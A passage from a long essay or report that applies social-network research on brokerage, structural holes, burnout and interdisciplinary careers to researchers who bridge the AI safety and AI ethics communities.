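The company rewarded brokers but made little use of their ideas. Ten months after the survey, Burt took a list of 100 ideas to the executive who now ran supply-chain operations, including the highest-rated ideas and all those from senior managers and executives. As far as the executive knew, only 16 of the 100 people who suggested them had tried to win support for their ideas. The executive may have missed some quiet efforts, and Burt doesn't say how many of the ideas the company adopted.

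Managers had mostly discussed their ideas with close colleagues. When they named someone they had discussed an idea with, it was usually one of the three people best connected to their other contacts. About 31% had told nobody. The 16 managers who tried to win support had talked to more distant contacts, and they tended to have lower network constraint and better ideas.

Burt concluded that good ideas came from people who connected groups, but that the ideas spread in a way that kept the groups apart. Managers in closed circles had their ideas dismissed, so they probably learned to keep quiet. Brokers received raises, but they discussed their ideas with their friends. In AI research, someone who knows both the safety and ethics communities could likewise publish a clever synthesis and get a better job because of it without bringing the two communities closer together.

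### Do contacts bring success, or success bring contacts?

Successful people attract contacts, so a high salary could as easily be a cause of a wide network as a result of it, especially since salary builds up over a whole career. In the company Burt studied, executives had an average of 12.6 discussion partners, while the lowest-ranked managers had 3.4.

The promotion result is harder to explain this way, because Burt measured the networks first and the promotions and raises afterwards. But the two could still have a common cause, since curious and ambitious people may make friends in other departments and also do the things that earn a promotion. Burt had one useful check on ability, the grades of 114 managers who had completed the company's leadership course. Among these managers, network position predicted the value of an idea, while the course grade didn't.

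One grade can't measure every personal quality, and Burt doesn't treat a network as a cause by itself. "Networks do not act," he writes; they are a setting in which people act. A stronger test would give some people new contacts at random and see whether they did better than the rest. The study didn't do this, so it shows only that brokers did well in this company and offers a plausible explanation.

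### What does constraint really measure?

*Reassessing Constraint's Meaning*, a recent paper in the journal *Strategy Science*, raises a more technical problem. It expands the square in the formula for constraint and finds that one part depends only on how many contacts a person has and how evenly the person's ties are spread among them. The rest depends on ties between the contacts, which determine whether there is a structural hole.

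The researchers calculated both parts for every person in about 84,000 simulated networks. In all but the small networks, nearly all the difference in constraint between people came from the first part. They then repeated two published studies that used real data, one on American industries and one on investment banks. Constraint correlated strongly with a simple index of how far ties are concentrated in a few partners, at 0.94 for the industries and 0.99 for the banks. When they separated out that index for the banks, the remaining part of constraint was associated with a larger market share, the opposite of what Burt's theory implies.

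This problem doesn't appear in the worked example above because everyone in it has four contacts, so constraint varies only with the ties between those contacts. In real networks the number of contacts varies widely. Someone with ten contacts who all know one another has a constraint of 0.36, which is better than M's 0.56 even though M spans a hole and the other person doesn't. In a co-authorship network that treats all ties as equal, a researcher whose only paper has 50 authors would have a constraint of 0.08. The index would therefore be a poor guide to brokers in AI unless it was adjusted for long author lists.

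Some of the advantage that Burt attributed to structural holes may therefore come from knowing more people. Burt found that the number of colleagues who named a manager as a discussion partner did little to help predict salary once constraint was in the model. The critics ask instead whether constraint adds anything once the number of contacts is in the model. Constraint and the number of contacts were closely correlated among the managers, so their effects are hard to separate.

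Burt's 2015 article partly answers this objection. It compares constraint with betweenness and with a count of "nonredundant" contacts, meaning contacts who don't duplicate one another, among bankers and in a supply-chain organisation. All three predicted achievement, and Burt concluded that they were roughly interchangeable. The result for betweenness helps most, because a person whose contacts all know one another has a betweenness of zero, however many contacts they have. The answer is only partial because betweenness also tends to rise with the number of contacts.

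*Reassessing Constraint's Meaning* recommends that researchers include the number of contacts in their models and see whether the structural measure still helps. It takes no position on whether the theory is right. That test seems the right standard for any study of brokers between AI safety and AI ethics, which should compare people with the same number of collaborators, some whose collaborators are all in one community and some who have collaborators in both.

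### Newer information, but less of it

Even if brokers span structural holes, they may not learn more than other people. *The Diversity-Bandwidth Trade-off* (Aral and Van Alstyne, 2011) points out that people talk less to distant contacts than to close colleagues. Suppose a distant contact sends five messages a month and four of them contain news, while a close colleague sends 40 and ten of them do. Each message from the distant contact is much more likely to contain news, but the colleague provides more news in total.

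Aral and Van Alstyne studied the content of email at an executive recruiting firm and found that contacts across a gap can provide less new information than frequent contacts. They say conditions favour bridging when people's information overlaps little, each contact has only shallow knowledge of a topic, and that knowledge changes slowly. When contacts know a subject deeply, or learn new things about it every week, talking to them regularly keeps providing new information.

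AI research seems to meet only the first condition well. Most safety papers don't mention AI ethics, and most ethics papers don't mention AI safety, so a contact on the other side should know many things a researcher doesn't. But specialists have deep knowledge, and the technology changes from month to month, so a researcher may learn less from meeting someone in the other community once a year than from talking to a close colleague every day.

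This suggests that a few close collaborators on the other side could be more useful than many acquaintances, the opposite of what one might expect from Granovetter's job seekers. A job tip fits in one sentence, but learning how another field thinks takes many conversations. Research by Tortoriello and Krackhardt, which Burt cites, offers some support. They found that managers who bridged organisational units were more likely to innovate if they and their contacts in the other unit also had contacts in common. A sole go-between like M may be well placed to control what passes between two groups, but less well placed to learn from them.

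### What must hold for researchers

The managers in Burt's study all worked for one company, whose leaders cared about the whole supply chain, could recognise an idea that would improve it, and could reward whoever suggested it. A researcher between AI safety and AI ethics may have nobody in that position. For the theory to apply, somebody must value the combination of the two fields' ideas and control something the researcher wants, such as a job, a grant or a say in policy.

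In Burt's account of creativity, an idea is worth whatever an audience thinks it is worth. Burt gives academic examples, including the popularity of the philosopher Jacques Derrida in both France and the United States, which have very different intellectual cultures. A broker therefore doesn't always need the approval of both sides. Someone who brings a safety technique into an audit for discrimination can succeed with an audience that cares only about discrimination. It is harder to find an audience for a new theory of how everyday harms could add up to a catastrophe, because the theory needs readers who take both kinds of harm seriously.

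Such an audience might be a funder with programmes in both areas, a regulator whose duties cover both, or a university department that hires for breadth. It would also need to know both fields well enough to tell a real synthesis from a superficial one. In the company, two experienced managers could make this judgement about each idea in a few words. A hiring committee of specialists from one field might not be able to.

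The returns to brokerage also depend on the broker's social standing, according to *Structural Holes Capstone, Cautions, and Enthusiasms*, so the same proposal may bring more credit to a well-known professor than to a newcomer. Together with the salary results, this suggests that established researchers who are free to choose their projects have the most to gain from connecting the two fields.

The gap between AI safety and AI ethics also resembles what Burt calls a *reinforced* structural hole, where the people on each side are closely tied to one another and tell stories about the other side. Burt expects such a hole to be harder to bridge, which could hurt the broker, but expects a successful bridge to carry more novel information. Among the bankers and in the supply-chain organisation, taking reinforcement into account didn't consistently improve predictions of who would do well. But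 people in those organisations shared an employer, who could reward work that crossed internal boundaries, while researchers in AI safety and AI ethics mostly don't share one.

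## When does brokerage harm the broker?

Brokering between two groups can harm the broker, even when it brings valuable news from both. Each group may doubt the broker's loyalty, expect the broker to follow its own rules, or fail to see the purpose of the broker's work. The extent of the harm depends on how the broker uses the position and which group, if any, the broker belongs to.

### Separating, passing on and introducing

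M, the broker in the nine-person network, could keep the safety researcher A and the ethics researcher P apart, carry ideas between them while they remain strangers, or introduce them. *Brokerage as a Process* (2014) distinguishes the same three approaches, under the names *tertius gaudens*, conduit and *tertius iungens*. Kwon and colleagues prefer *tertius separans*, "the third who separates", to *tertius gaudens*, "the third who benefits", because brokers can also benefit from bringing people together. They use *tertius separans* for any broker who leaves the two sides unconnected, including one who faithfully carries ideas between them.

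The three approaches carry different risks. If M hides P's work from A to stay indispensable, A may find out and stop trusting M. Carrying ideas between them is more honest, but it takes continual effort, and M will probably be blamed for a bad translation. Introducing A to P may earn M some gratitude, but it weakens M's position as a broker. If A and P then write a paper together, M's betweenness falls from 57% to 17%, because A's colleagues C and D can now reach P, R and S without going through M.

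This loss isn't always serious. Some introductions leave the broker with nothing more to do, but after others the broker is still essential, for example because A and P need M to explain what each means by "harm". Kwon and colleagues also cite research suggesting that keeping people apart works better in competitive markets where few people know one another, while introducing them works better in cooperative settings where many do. Keeping them apart gives the broker access to new information, but introductions help people combine ideas and put them into practice. A team that wants to test one AI model for both discrimination and dangerous capabilities will need people from both sides to work together.

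Most brokers probably mix these approaches. In *How Do Brokers Broker?*, Quintane and Carnabuci (2016) analysed emails at a medium-sized company whose work depended on specialist knowledge, and repeated the analysis on other data. Compared with people whose contacts mostly knew one another, brokers passed on more information through brief exchanges with people outside their long-term contacts, and they were more likely to stay in the middle of those exchanges. With long-term contacts, they were more likely to help the two parties talk directly.

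If researchers behave in the same way, M would be more likely to introduce two old co-authors to each other than two people M had just met at a conference. The gap between the communities would then close slowly, even if many people carried news across it.

### Which group the broker belongs to

The sociologists Roberto Fernandez and Roger Gould sort brokers by group membership. Kwon and colleagues describe the scheme's five roles, which apply easily to AI research.

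| Role | What the broker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Connects members of the broker's own group | A safety researcher puts two safety laboratories in touch |
| Gatekeeper | Brings another group's knowledge into the broker's own | A safety researcher teaches colleagues a method for auditing bias |
| Representative | Takes the broker's own group's knowledge to another | An ethics researcher presents work from FAccT to a safety laboratory |
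| Itinerant broker | Connects members of a group the broker doesn't belong to | A statistician introduces two ethics teams |
| Liaison | Connects members of two groups, belonging to neither | A policy analyst brings a safety team and an ethics team together |

A safety insider who imports ethics work is a gatekeeper. Safety colleagues already know the insider and may accept a recommendation they would ignore from a stranger. Ethics researchers may be less pleased, especially if the insider adopts a method but leaves out the criticism of powerful companies that came with it.

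An ethics insider who imports safety work is also a gatekeeper, but may meet more resistance from other ethics researchers. Those who accept the Distraction Argument, that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from present harm, could regard importing safety work as part of the problem. The safety insider who imports ethics work faces a milder objection, that the work is too vague to use.

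A broker who belongs to neither community, such as the policy analyst, can't betray either. But the analyst has no colleagues on either side to vouch for their work, and may not know either field well enough to notice errors in translating between them.

### Distrust and bypass

M may have to tell safety researchers that discrimination matters and ethics researchers that extinction does. People who hear only one of these messages may conclude that M belongs to the other side, while those who hear both may think M says whatever each audience wants to hear.

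A talent for brokering could make this suspicion worse. According to Kwon and colleagues, people who adjust their behaviour to fit in with those around them tend to occupy broker positions, although a meta-analysis found that personality in general had a fairly small effect. Adaptability helps a person get along with two groups, but it can look like insincerity to anyone who sees the person with both.

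*The Strain of Spanning Structural Holes* (2023), a study of burnout among brokers, cites earlier research in which group members saw brokers as untrustworthy or lacking legitimacy. Colleagues who see a broker this way may offer less support and cooperation, so the broker has to work harder to get the same information.

*Bridges, brokers and boundary spanners in collaborative networks*, a systematic review, describes some contrary evidence from Luo's research on Chinese and Taiwanese technology firms, where colleagues considered go-betweens in advice networks more trustworthy than other people. Luo also expected go-betweens to increase cooperation and general trust in the company, but the data didn't support this. The trust may have come before the go-between role, since people prefer to take advice through someone they already trust. The go-betweens also shared an employer and presumably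 some goals with their colleagues, which makes them less suspect than someone who works between rival communities.

Even a trusted broker can lose the position if the two sides start talking to each other. Golub, Stovel and Meyersson Milgrom (2011), in *Stabilizing brokerage*, call brokerage a "fragile relationship" and identify three mechanisms that can stabilise it: social isolation, broker capture and organisational grafting.

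In AI research, isolation might mean the broker has no close friends in either community and therefore no obvious favourites. Capture might mean a safety laboratory employs the broker and pays for all their work with ethics researchers. This can make the arrangement last, even though it sounds like a failure of brokerage, because everyone knows whose interests the broker serves and can allow for them. Grafting might mean attaching the work to an institute with ties to both communities, so that contact continues if one person leaves.

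All three would probably harm the broker in some way, even if they keep the two groups in contact. An isolated broker lacks friends to turn to after a bad week, and a captured one can't easily criticise their employer. A broker inside an institute is easier to replace.

### Two sets of rules

The sociologist David Krackhardt argued that a broker who belongs to two close groups has less freedom than other people, because both groups enforce their rules. He called such relationships "ties that torture". His argument starts from Simmel's claim that adding a third person completely changes a relationship between two people, while adding a fourth or fifth changes it much less. Three people can have group norms because one can see how another treats the third, disapprove, and tell somebody.

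Krackhardt called a tie *Simmelian* if it is inside a clique, which is a group of at least three people who all have mutual ties, where nobody outside the group has mutual ties with all of them. *Measures of Simmelian Tie Strength, Simmelian Brokerage, and, the Simmelianly Brokered* (Dekker, 2006) reports that Krackhardt expected these ties to reduce a person's individuality and bargaining power, but also to make conflicts easier to resolve. A *Simmelian broker* belongs to two such cliques and is the only link between them.

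M already fits this description, as a member of one clique with A and B and another with P and Q. Suppose M goes on to write papers with all eight others. M's betweenness is still 57%, since M remains the only route between the two sides. But three times as many people can now observe each of M's relationships. For example, only B used to have ties to both M and A, and now C and D do too.

One of Dekker's measures counts these shared contacts, on the reasoning that norms constrain people more when more people can watch and gossip. On a stricter reading of Simmel, one shared contact is enough and more add nothing. Dekker offers measures for both readings and leaves the choice to the researcher. In either case, betweenness can't distinguish a broker with a few collaborators on each side from one whom both communities watch closely.

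The rules sometimes conflict. Suppose M discovers an easy way to make a widely used chatbot give dangerous instructions. M's safety colleagues may expect M to tell the developer privately and publish nothing until there is a fix. M's ethics colleagues may expect M to publish at once, so that the public can hold the company to account. M will disappoint at least one group whatever M does, whereas someone with close ties to only one community would know what to do.

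Similar conflicts arise between friendship and work. *When brokerage between friendship cliques endangers trust* (2021), Faculti's interview with the researcher Martin Kilduff, points out that friends expect openness and favouritism, while organisations expect discretion and neutrality. People who divide their time between several circles of friends at work feel this conflict most sharply. Kilduff argues that people trust such brokers more if the broker's personality suits the role.

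Dekker concludes from role theory that Simmelian brokerage harms performance, but proposes measures without testing them on people. But Tortoriello and Krackhardt's findings on innovation suggest a benefit, because the people who restrict a broker may also help the broker learn. The harm should be greatest when the two groups make incompatible demands, and when no other member of both groups can share the blame.

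The sociologists Balázs Vedres and David Stark take a more hopeful view of double membership. They use the term *structural fold* for an overlap between two close-knit groups, where the people or companies in the overlap are full insiders in both. These insiders know each group's methods from long experience, so they can combine them in ways a visitor couldn't. Vedres and Stark found that Hungarian business groups with folds performed better. Their later work with Mathijs de Vaan suggested that overlaps help creative teams most when the groups think very differently.

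The Hungarian groups with more folds were also more likely to break up into smaller ones. Overlapping membership can disrupt trust and coordination, so some of the harm falls on the groups. For example, a safety laboratory where half the staff also belong to the ethics community might produce unusually original work and then split over whether to accept a company's money.

A fold and Simmelian brokerage can look alike to the broker, since both involve full membership of two groups. But a fold doesn't require anyone to be the only link. If M, A and P all belonged to both communities, none of them would have to do all the explaining of one side to the other, or have much control over what passed between the communities.

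### Work that fits no category

Brokers can also lose out with people who have nothing against them. Ezra Zuckerman studied this problem in the American stock market, where analysts specialise by industry and investors rely on their judgement. In a 1999 article, he found that a company's shares traded at a discount if the analysts who specialised in its industries didn't cover it.

People usually choose in two stages. They first rule out whatever they can't compare with the other options, then look for the best of what remains. Being different helps only at the second stage. A company that makes both steel and software may be a good investment, but an analyst who follows only one of those industries can't easily judge it.

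A researcher with five good papers on alignment and five on fairness could have the same difficulty. A committee that wants an alignment specialist may count only the five alignment papers and compare them with another candidate's ten, and a committee that wants a fairness specialist may do the same with the fairness papers. The researcher could come second both times even if neither committee dislikes the other field. The committees aren't necessarily wrong, though, because someone who divides their time between two fields may know less about each.

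Distrust and illegibility call for different remedies. More personal contact might persuade a suspicious colleague that M is honest, but would help less with a committee that has no category for M's work and needs a better explanation of it. Kwon and colleagues describe "cultural brokers", who connect ideas from different ways of talking so that each audience accepts them more readily. Such a person might present a study of biased training data to safety researchers as a study of how systems fail in unfamiliar conditions. But if the translation goes too far, the ethics researchers who did the study might no longer recognise it.

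Brokering is also easy to overlook. Kwon and colleagues report that people tend to see ties in their networks where there are holes. A department head who assumes that AI safety and AI ethics researchers already talk often will see little value in someone who connects them.

### The strain of the work

Brokering can also be exhausting. *The Strain of Spanning Structural Holes* (*Organization Science*) explains burnout as an imbalance between the demands on a person and the person's resources. Brokers have to absorb unfamiliar information, translate it and adapt to different norms, often with less trust and support than other people get. Introducing the two sides should help, because they can then explain themselves to each other instead of leaving all of that work to the broker.

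The researchers tested this in three studies. The first followed 1,536 employees of a private South American university over five months, using records of who emailed whom and when, but not the emails' contents. Suppose Ana emails Ben, and Ben emails Carlos within the next 24 hours. If Ana and Carlos then email each other within another 24 hours, the gap between them counts as closed; otherwise it counts as open.

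Each employee's score was the number of gaps that stayed open minus the number that closed, divided by the total number of gaps. It runs from −1, if every gap closed, to +1, if none did. Someone with 80 open gaps and 20 closed ones would score 0.6. At the end of the five months, the employees answered questions about burnout and how often they were hostile to others.

Employees who left more gaps open reported more burnout, but the correlation was only 0.11, so the score accounted for about 1% of the variation in burnout. The association remained after the researchers controlled for age, rank, occupation and other differences. Burnout was more strongly correlated with hostility, at 0.36.

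They also report that people in broker positions were more burnt out, regardless of how they used the position. This finding is hard to interpret because they measured position by constraint, which is *low* for people with many structural holes, and the coefficient was positive. Unless they reversed the scale, which they don't mention doing, the result means that people with *fewer* structural holes were more burnt out.

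The second study surveyed 242 employees of American organisations. One day they reported how often they had introduced colleagues or kept them apart, and how burnt out they felt. The next day they reported any abusive behaviour, such as telling someone they were incompetent. Each kind of brokering was associated with burnout when the researchers examined it separately. When they included both in the same model, each extra point for keeping people apart (on a seven-point scale) was associated with 0.41 more points of burnout. The figure for introducing people was 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero.

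Keeping colleagues apart had a small estimated effect on the next day's abuse through burnout (0.06, 95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.12). People who often introduced colleagues as well as separating them were no better protected. The survey measured brokering and burnout on the same day, so some people may have kept colleagues apart because they were already too tired to arrange a meeting. In an additional survey of 134 employees, however, the association between separating colleagues and burnout remained after accounting for earlier burnout.

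In the third study, an experiment, 273 employed adults thought of two real work contacts and imagined working with them in a newly merged company. They were randomly assigned to imagine keeping the two apart, bringing them together, or working with two people who already knew each other. They wrote a short essay about what they would do and how they would feel.

| Imagined task | Average burnout (1 to 7) |
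|---|---|
| Keep two strangers apart | 4.75 |
| Bring two strangers together | 2.51 |
| Work with two people who know each other | 2.35 |

The gap of 2.24 points between separating and introducing is about 1.4 standard deviations, a much larger effect than the correlation of 0.11 at the university. Participants then read about a subordinate who kept making the same mistake, and said how abusively they would respond. Separating increased abuse by an estimated 0.67 points through burnout, but a direct effect of −0.31 points, which was not statistically significant, partly offset this. The total difference in abuse was therefore only about a third of a point.

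Random assignment means the scenario caused the difference in the answers. Months of real brokering might not have the same effect, because the participants only imagined the task and could easily guess that keeping colleagues apart is supposed to feel unpleasant. Real brokers are also rarely told to act as a barrier. Together, the studies are good evidence that keeping people apart is more tiring than introducing them, and weaker evidence that the effect at work is large.

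The more important limitation for researchers between AI safety and AI ethics is that the email score can't distinguish keeping people apart from passing ideas between them. In both cases, Ana and Carlos never write to each other. Someone who summarises safety papers for an ethics team every month would get a high score even if they never discouraged contact. The experiment did distinguish the two behaviours, but it tested only deliberately keeping people apart, so it remains unclear how much strain comes from honestly passing ideas between them.

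The purpose of the work may matter too. The study cites research on community health workers who gained status by keeping doctors and lawyers apart, acting as a useful buffer between the professions. It also suggests that brokers alternate between brokering and time in a close group, where they can recover and rebuild trust. A researcher might spend most of the year with one team and occasionally take on a joint project.

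### Unequal returns

In *The gender of social capital* (1998), Burt found that senior men whose networks had many structural holes tended to be promoted early, while women with such networks fell behind. The women did better when they borrowed the network of a well-placed sponsor.

Burt attributes this to legitimacy. Before people accept a broker's proposal, they want to know whether the broker is entitled to make it. If colleagues don't see someone as a full member of the group, that person's wide range of contacts may look like meddling. A sponsor can vouch for the person and make introductions. The argument isn't limited to women, and in AI research it could apply to a doctoral student, a philosopher in a laboratory of engineers, or anyone who has recently arrived from the other community.

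Borrowing a network looks like a mistake when judged by constraint, the usual measure. A student with four equal ties to people who don't know one another has a constraint of 0.25, the lowest possible for four equal ties. If one of the four is a supervisor who knows the other three, constraint rises to 0.68, because the student can hardly deal with anyone without the supervisor's involvement. The general theory of structural holes predicts that the student will do worse in the second case, but Burt's theory of legitimacy predicts that the student may do better, since three people now have a reason to take the student's ideas seriously.

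Dekker points out that when a sponsor introduces a protégé to people the sponsor already knows, each introduction creates a group of three with mutual ties. If these contacts don't know one another, the protégé becomes a Simmelian broker, the position that Krackhardt expected to be harmful. The two theories could both be right if the sponsor's support is worth more to a newcomer than the freedom the newcomer gives up. A senior researcher, who already has standing, would have less reason to give up that freedom.

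Later work extends the idea from gender to status in general. *Embedded Brokerage* (2014) argues that high status makes would-be brokers more attractive, gives them more chances to broker and eases concerns about their proposals. It also finds status and structural holes so closely related that researchers should analyse them together. Status may also help explain why executives gained most from brokerage in Burt's study of managers, since they may have needed less help to be believed.

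The effect of sponsorship is difficult to test because sponsors choose whom to help. If a famous professor picks the most promising students, those students will do well with or without the professor's contacts. A sponsor can also usually vouch for someone in only one community. A prominent safety supervisor may give a student credibility with safety researchers but reduce it with ethics researchers, so the student might need a second sponsor in ethics.

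### What the theories predict

The theories suggest that brokerage is most likely to harm a junior researcher who is the only link between two hostile communities, belongs fully to both, and depends on them for jobs. An established professor with a grant for joint work is in nearly the opposite position. Most people fall somewhere between, and an advantage can make up for a weakness elsewhere. For example, a funder who wants both kinds of expertise can protect a junior broker from a good deal of disapproval.

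Hostility is the hardest condition to judge, because it can both hurt and protect the broker. The predictions below rest largely on research about companies, and they cover how the broker fares, not what happens to the gap between the communities.

| Condition | Predicted outcome for the broker |
|---|---|
| Senior, with a free choice of projects | Gains the most, because status eases doubts |
| Junior or newly arrived | Gains little alone and does better with a sponsor |
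| Little hostility between the groups | Meets little distrust, but the groups can easily bypass the broker |
| Strong hostility between the groups | Has rarer information and is harder to bypass, but meets more distrust |
| A third party pays for combined work | Can gain even if neither group approves |
| Nobody pays for combined work | Tends to lose, because each group judges the work by its own standards |
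| Belongs to one group | Has support at home, but the other group suspects bias |
| Belongs to both groups | Understands both well, but has to satisfy two sets of rules |
| Belongs to neither group | Is freer than an insider, but has nobody to vouch for the work |

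## Do scientists who cross fields gain or lose by it?

Scientists who combine distant fields tend to write papers that attract more citations. But they publish fewer papers, win a smaller share of the grants they apply for and, if their early work is very interdisciplinary, stop publishing sooner. Nobody seems to have collected similar figures for people who work across AI safety and AI ethics, so research on other sciences is the best available guide.

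### Papers with unusual references

The best-known evidence of a gain is in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2013), which examined the reference lists of 17.9 million articles. The study counted how often each pair of journals appeared together in a reference list, and compared that count with a null model that shuffled citations between papers but kept each paper's number of citations the same. A pair is conventional if it appears more often than in the null model, and unusual if it appears less often. In 1980, for example, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* made a conventional pair with *Experientia* and an unusual one with *Life Sciences*.

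Uzzi and colleagues sorted papers by how conventional their typical pair was and by whether at least a tenth of their pairs were unusual. A paper was a "hit" if it was in the top 5% for citations eight years after publication. The table gives the share of hits among papers from 1990 to 2000.

| Typical pair of references | At least a tenth unusual | Fewer unusual pairs |
|---|---|---|
| More conventional than in most papers | 9.1% | 5.8% |
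| Less conventional than in most papers | 5.3% | 2.1% |

The most successful papers were therefore very conventional, with a few unexpected references. Papers with unusual references but a less conventional core did barely better than the 5% average. If AI research follows the same pattern, an alignment paper that cites mostly familiar work and adds a few studies of workplace surveillance is more likely to succeed than one that builds a new framework from many unrelated fields.

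However, about 60% of the journal pairs that crossed disciplines in the 1990s were not unusual, meaning they appeared together at least as often as chance would predict. Half of the papers with three or more authors had enough unusual pairs for the successful mixture, compared with 36% of papers by a single author, so a researcher may not need to master both fields alone.

### More citations, fewer papers

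A hit tells us about a paper, and its author may have written little else. Leahey, Beckman and Stanko (2015), in *Prominent but Less Productive*, a draft of an article published in 2017, looked at whole publication records. They studied 854 scientists at American university research centres with industry partners, who had written about 32,000 articles. They scored each article by the subjects of the work it cited:

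`Score = 1 − Σ_ij ( s_ij × p_i × p_j )`

Here p_i is the share of references in subject i, and s_ij is the similarity between subjects i and j, which is 1 when i and j are the same subject. Suppose an article's references are split evenly between two subjects. If the subjects are close, with a similarity of 0.8, the score is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25 + 2 × 0.25 × 0.8), or 0.1. If they are distant, with a similarity of 0.1, the score is 0.45.

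A scientist's interdisciplinarity score is the average over all their articles. In Leahey and colleagues' model, a scientist at the 80th percentile had published 24 articles, compared with 26 for a scientist at the 20th percentile. With the number of articles held constant, the more interdisciplinary scientist had 297 citations instead of 253. When they also counted the citations lost by publishing less, the overall effect of interdisciplinarity on citations was slightly negative. The usual summary, that interdisciplinary scientists gain prominence and lose a little output, therefore overstates the benefit to them.

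The loss of output seems to arise during the research, before peer review. In two journals that Leahey and colleagues checked, interdisciplinary articles didn't spend longer under review. Among preprints by the same scientists, those that later reached a journal were slightly more interdisciplinary than those that didn't. The loss was smaller when co-authors had worked together before, which suggests that much of it comes from learning to understand one another. In a 2017 summary of the published article, Leahey also identifies planning, coordinating and conducting the research as the largest hurdle.

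Citing many subjects reduced output only when the subjects were dissimilar, and scientists in fields where interdisciplinary work is common lost little or no output. Scientists who wrote separate papers in different subjects did not publish less, and may have published more, though the evidence for an increase is weaker. Since mixed papers are rare, many of the mixed authors in Roytburg and Miller's data probably write about safety in one paper and ethics in another, and may avoid most of the loss in output that comes from combining the two.

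### Grant applications

Most studies of funding cover only the successful applications. *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, 2016) covers all 18,476 proposals submitted to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme from 2010 to 2014, including the rejected ones. Applicants chose from 1,238 research fields and said what percentage of the project belonged to each. Bromham and colleagues turned these percentages into a score, using a formula that biologists use to compare the diversity of species. The score runs from 0 for a project in one field to 1 for a project divided evenly between very distant fields.

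Bromham and colleagues' fitted curve puts the chance of funding at 20.5% for a score of 0 and 14.7% for a score of 1. If outcomes are independent, a researcher who applies three times would have a 50% chance of winning at least one grant with scores of 0, and a 38% chance with scores of 1. The penalty appeared in nearly every field and remained after they accounted for the type of institution and the number of investigators. They had no measure of the proposals' quality, so they couldn't tell whether reviewers were biased against interdisciplinary projects or the projects were weaker on average.

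British data seem to show the opposite. *Interdisciplinary researchers attain better performance in funding* (Sun, Livan and colleagues, 2021) analysed 44,419 grants that seven research councils awarded between 2006 and 2018. It counted anyone with grants from at least two councils as interdisciplinary, because each council covers its own group of disciplines.

These people were brokers in the network of joint projects. They had higher betweenness than investigators funded by a single council, and also scored higher on another index of brokerage:

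`Brokerage = 1 − t × (k − 1) / k`

Here k is the number of collaborators and t is the share of collaborator pairs that have worked together. In the nine-person network, M scores 0.75 because only two of the six pairs of M's co-authors have a joint paper. C, whose co-authors have all written with one another, scores 0.33.

Sun and colleagues matched 958 interdisciplinary investigators with specialists who had similar grant records. The two groups reported about the same number of papers, but the interdisciplinary investigators' papers received fewer citations in their first five years. Sun and colleagues also matched 709 pairs on their records from 2006 to 2010 and followed them until 2018. In these pairs, the interdisciplinary investigators won more and larger grants than the specialists.

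The British and Australian results are compatible. Bromham and colleagues measured the chance that a proposal succeeds, while Sun and colleagues measured how much money went to people who had already won grants. The British data therefore leave out anyone who applied to two councils and got nothing from either. Sun and colleagues accept that interdisciplinary investigators may have a lower success rate, but those investigators would then have to submit many more proposals than specialists to win the funding they did. That is plausible, since people whose work suits two councils have more places to apply.

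### Changing topic

A researcher can also cross fields by leaving one for another. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Hill and colleagues reported a "pivot penalty": the further scientists moved from their previous work, the less impact their new papers had. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) summarises the explanation as the loss of expertise, reputation and professional contacts when scientists move. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a referee praises the data but suggests that the timing of rewards or changes in journals' preferences might explain part of the penalty, and questions the use of journals instead of fields to measure distance.

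Timing is a serious concern for all research that counts citations. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan argued in 2017 that novel work tends to be recognized late, so an early count can make it look like a failure. Sun and colleagues say their citation finding might change if they could count for longer than five years. But late citations may be of little use to the author, because a hiring committee that meets three years after a paper comes out can't give credit for citations that arrive in year ten.

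*Become a better you* (2021), in contrast to the pivot penalty, reports that scientists who changed direction more between their early and late papers had a larger increase in citations per paper. The two findings use different comparisons, and this one has two weaknesses. It omits anyone who changed topic and then left science, because it needs both early and late papers from each person. It also measures improvement relative to a scientist's early papers. People whose first topic attracted few citations had more room to improve and more reason to change topic, so they might have improved anyway.

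Xiang and colleagues avoid the first problem for part of their study by analysing people before their research careers begin, using 171,347 applications for doctoral places at a large American university from 2013 to 2023. In 38.5% of the applications, the applicant's previous degree was in a different subject from the programme. The researchers measured the distance between subjects by comparing the words in published abstracts.

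An average change of subject lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a baseline of 15%, after adjusting for grades, test scores and other differences. A drop of 0.06 in undergraduate grade point average had about the same effect. Among students who enrolled, those who had made an average change were 10.7% less likely to graduate at any given time than those who had stayed in their subject. Those who had changed had no more publications or citations, and were no more likely to be among the top fifth of their cohort.

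A referee from the new field seemed to help. The penalty was about three quarters smaller for applicants who had one, which fits the theory that newcomers need a sponsor. The difference was statistically significant on the two alternative measures of distance, but not on the main one.

These are small disadvantages, and the figures for students who enrolled are hard to interpret. They could understate the disadvantage, because a committee that admits someone from another subject may have seen an unusual strength in that person. They could also overstate it, because people who like novelty may be more likely both to change subject and to leave a programme.

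### Who stops publishing

Berkes, Marion and colleagues (2024), in *Slow convergence*, give the strongest evidence that crossing fields can be associated with a short career. They followed 154,021 people who earned doctorates in biomedical fields between 1970 and 2013. They used 14 broad disciplines and scored each paper by the share of its references outside its main discipline. They then gave each person the median score of their papers from around the time of the doctorate. They counted a career as over when someone published nothing for five years.

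Researchers who started out with moderate interdisciplinarity scores kept publishing the longest. It took more than 20 years for half of them to stop, whereas half of the most interdisciplinary 1% had stopped by year eight. The next 9% and the quarter with the lowest scores also stopped sooner than the moderate group.

Chance may have exaggerated this pattern. Somebody with a single early paper can easily get an extreme score, while the median of ten papers is likely to be closer to the middle. People with only one paper are also more likely to leave research, whatever they study. Berkes and colleagues' survival curves are simple shares of each group and don't adjust for the number of early papers. Differences in that number could explain part of the high exit rate at both ends, though the curves alone don't show how much.

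Researchers who stop publishing haven't necessarily failed. A biologist who joins a drug company may publish nothing for five years and be happy with the move. But Berkes and colleagues cite other research in which interdisciplinary graduates had lower starting salaries and less stable jobs, so moves like this are unlikely to explain every departure.

### Good papers and short careers

But in the same biomedical data, interdisciplinary papers were also less likely to flop, even compared with other papers by the same author. Berkes and colleagues defined a flop as a paper with 11 citations or fewer, which put it in the bottom quarter. A paper whose references all came from one discipline was about 18 percentage points more likely to flop than one with even slightly broader references.

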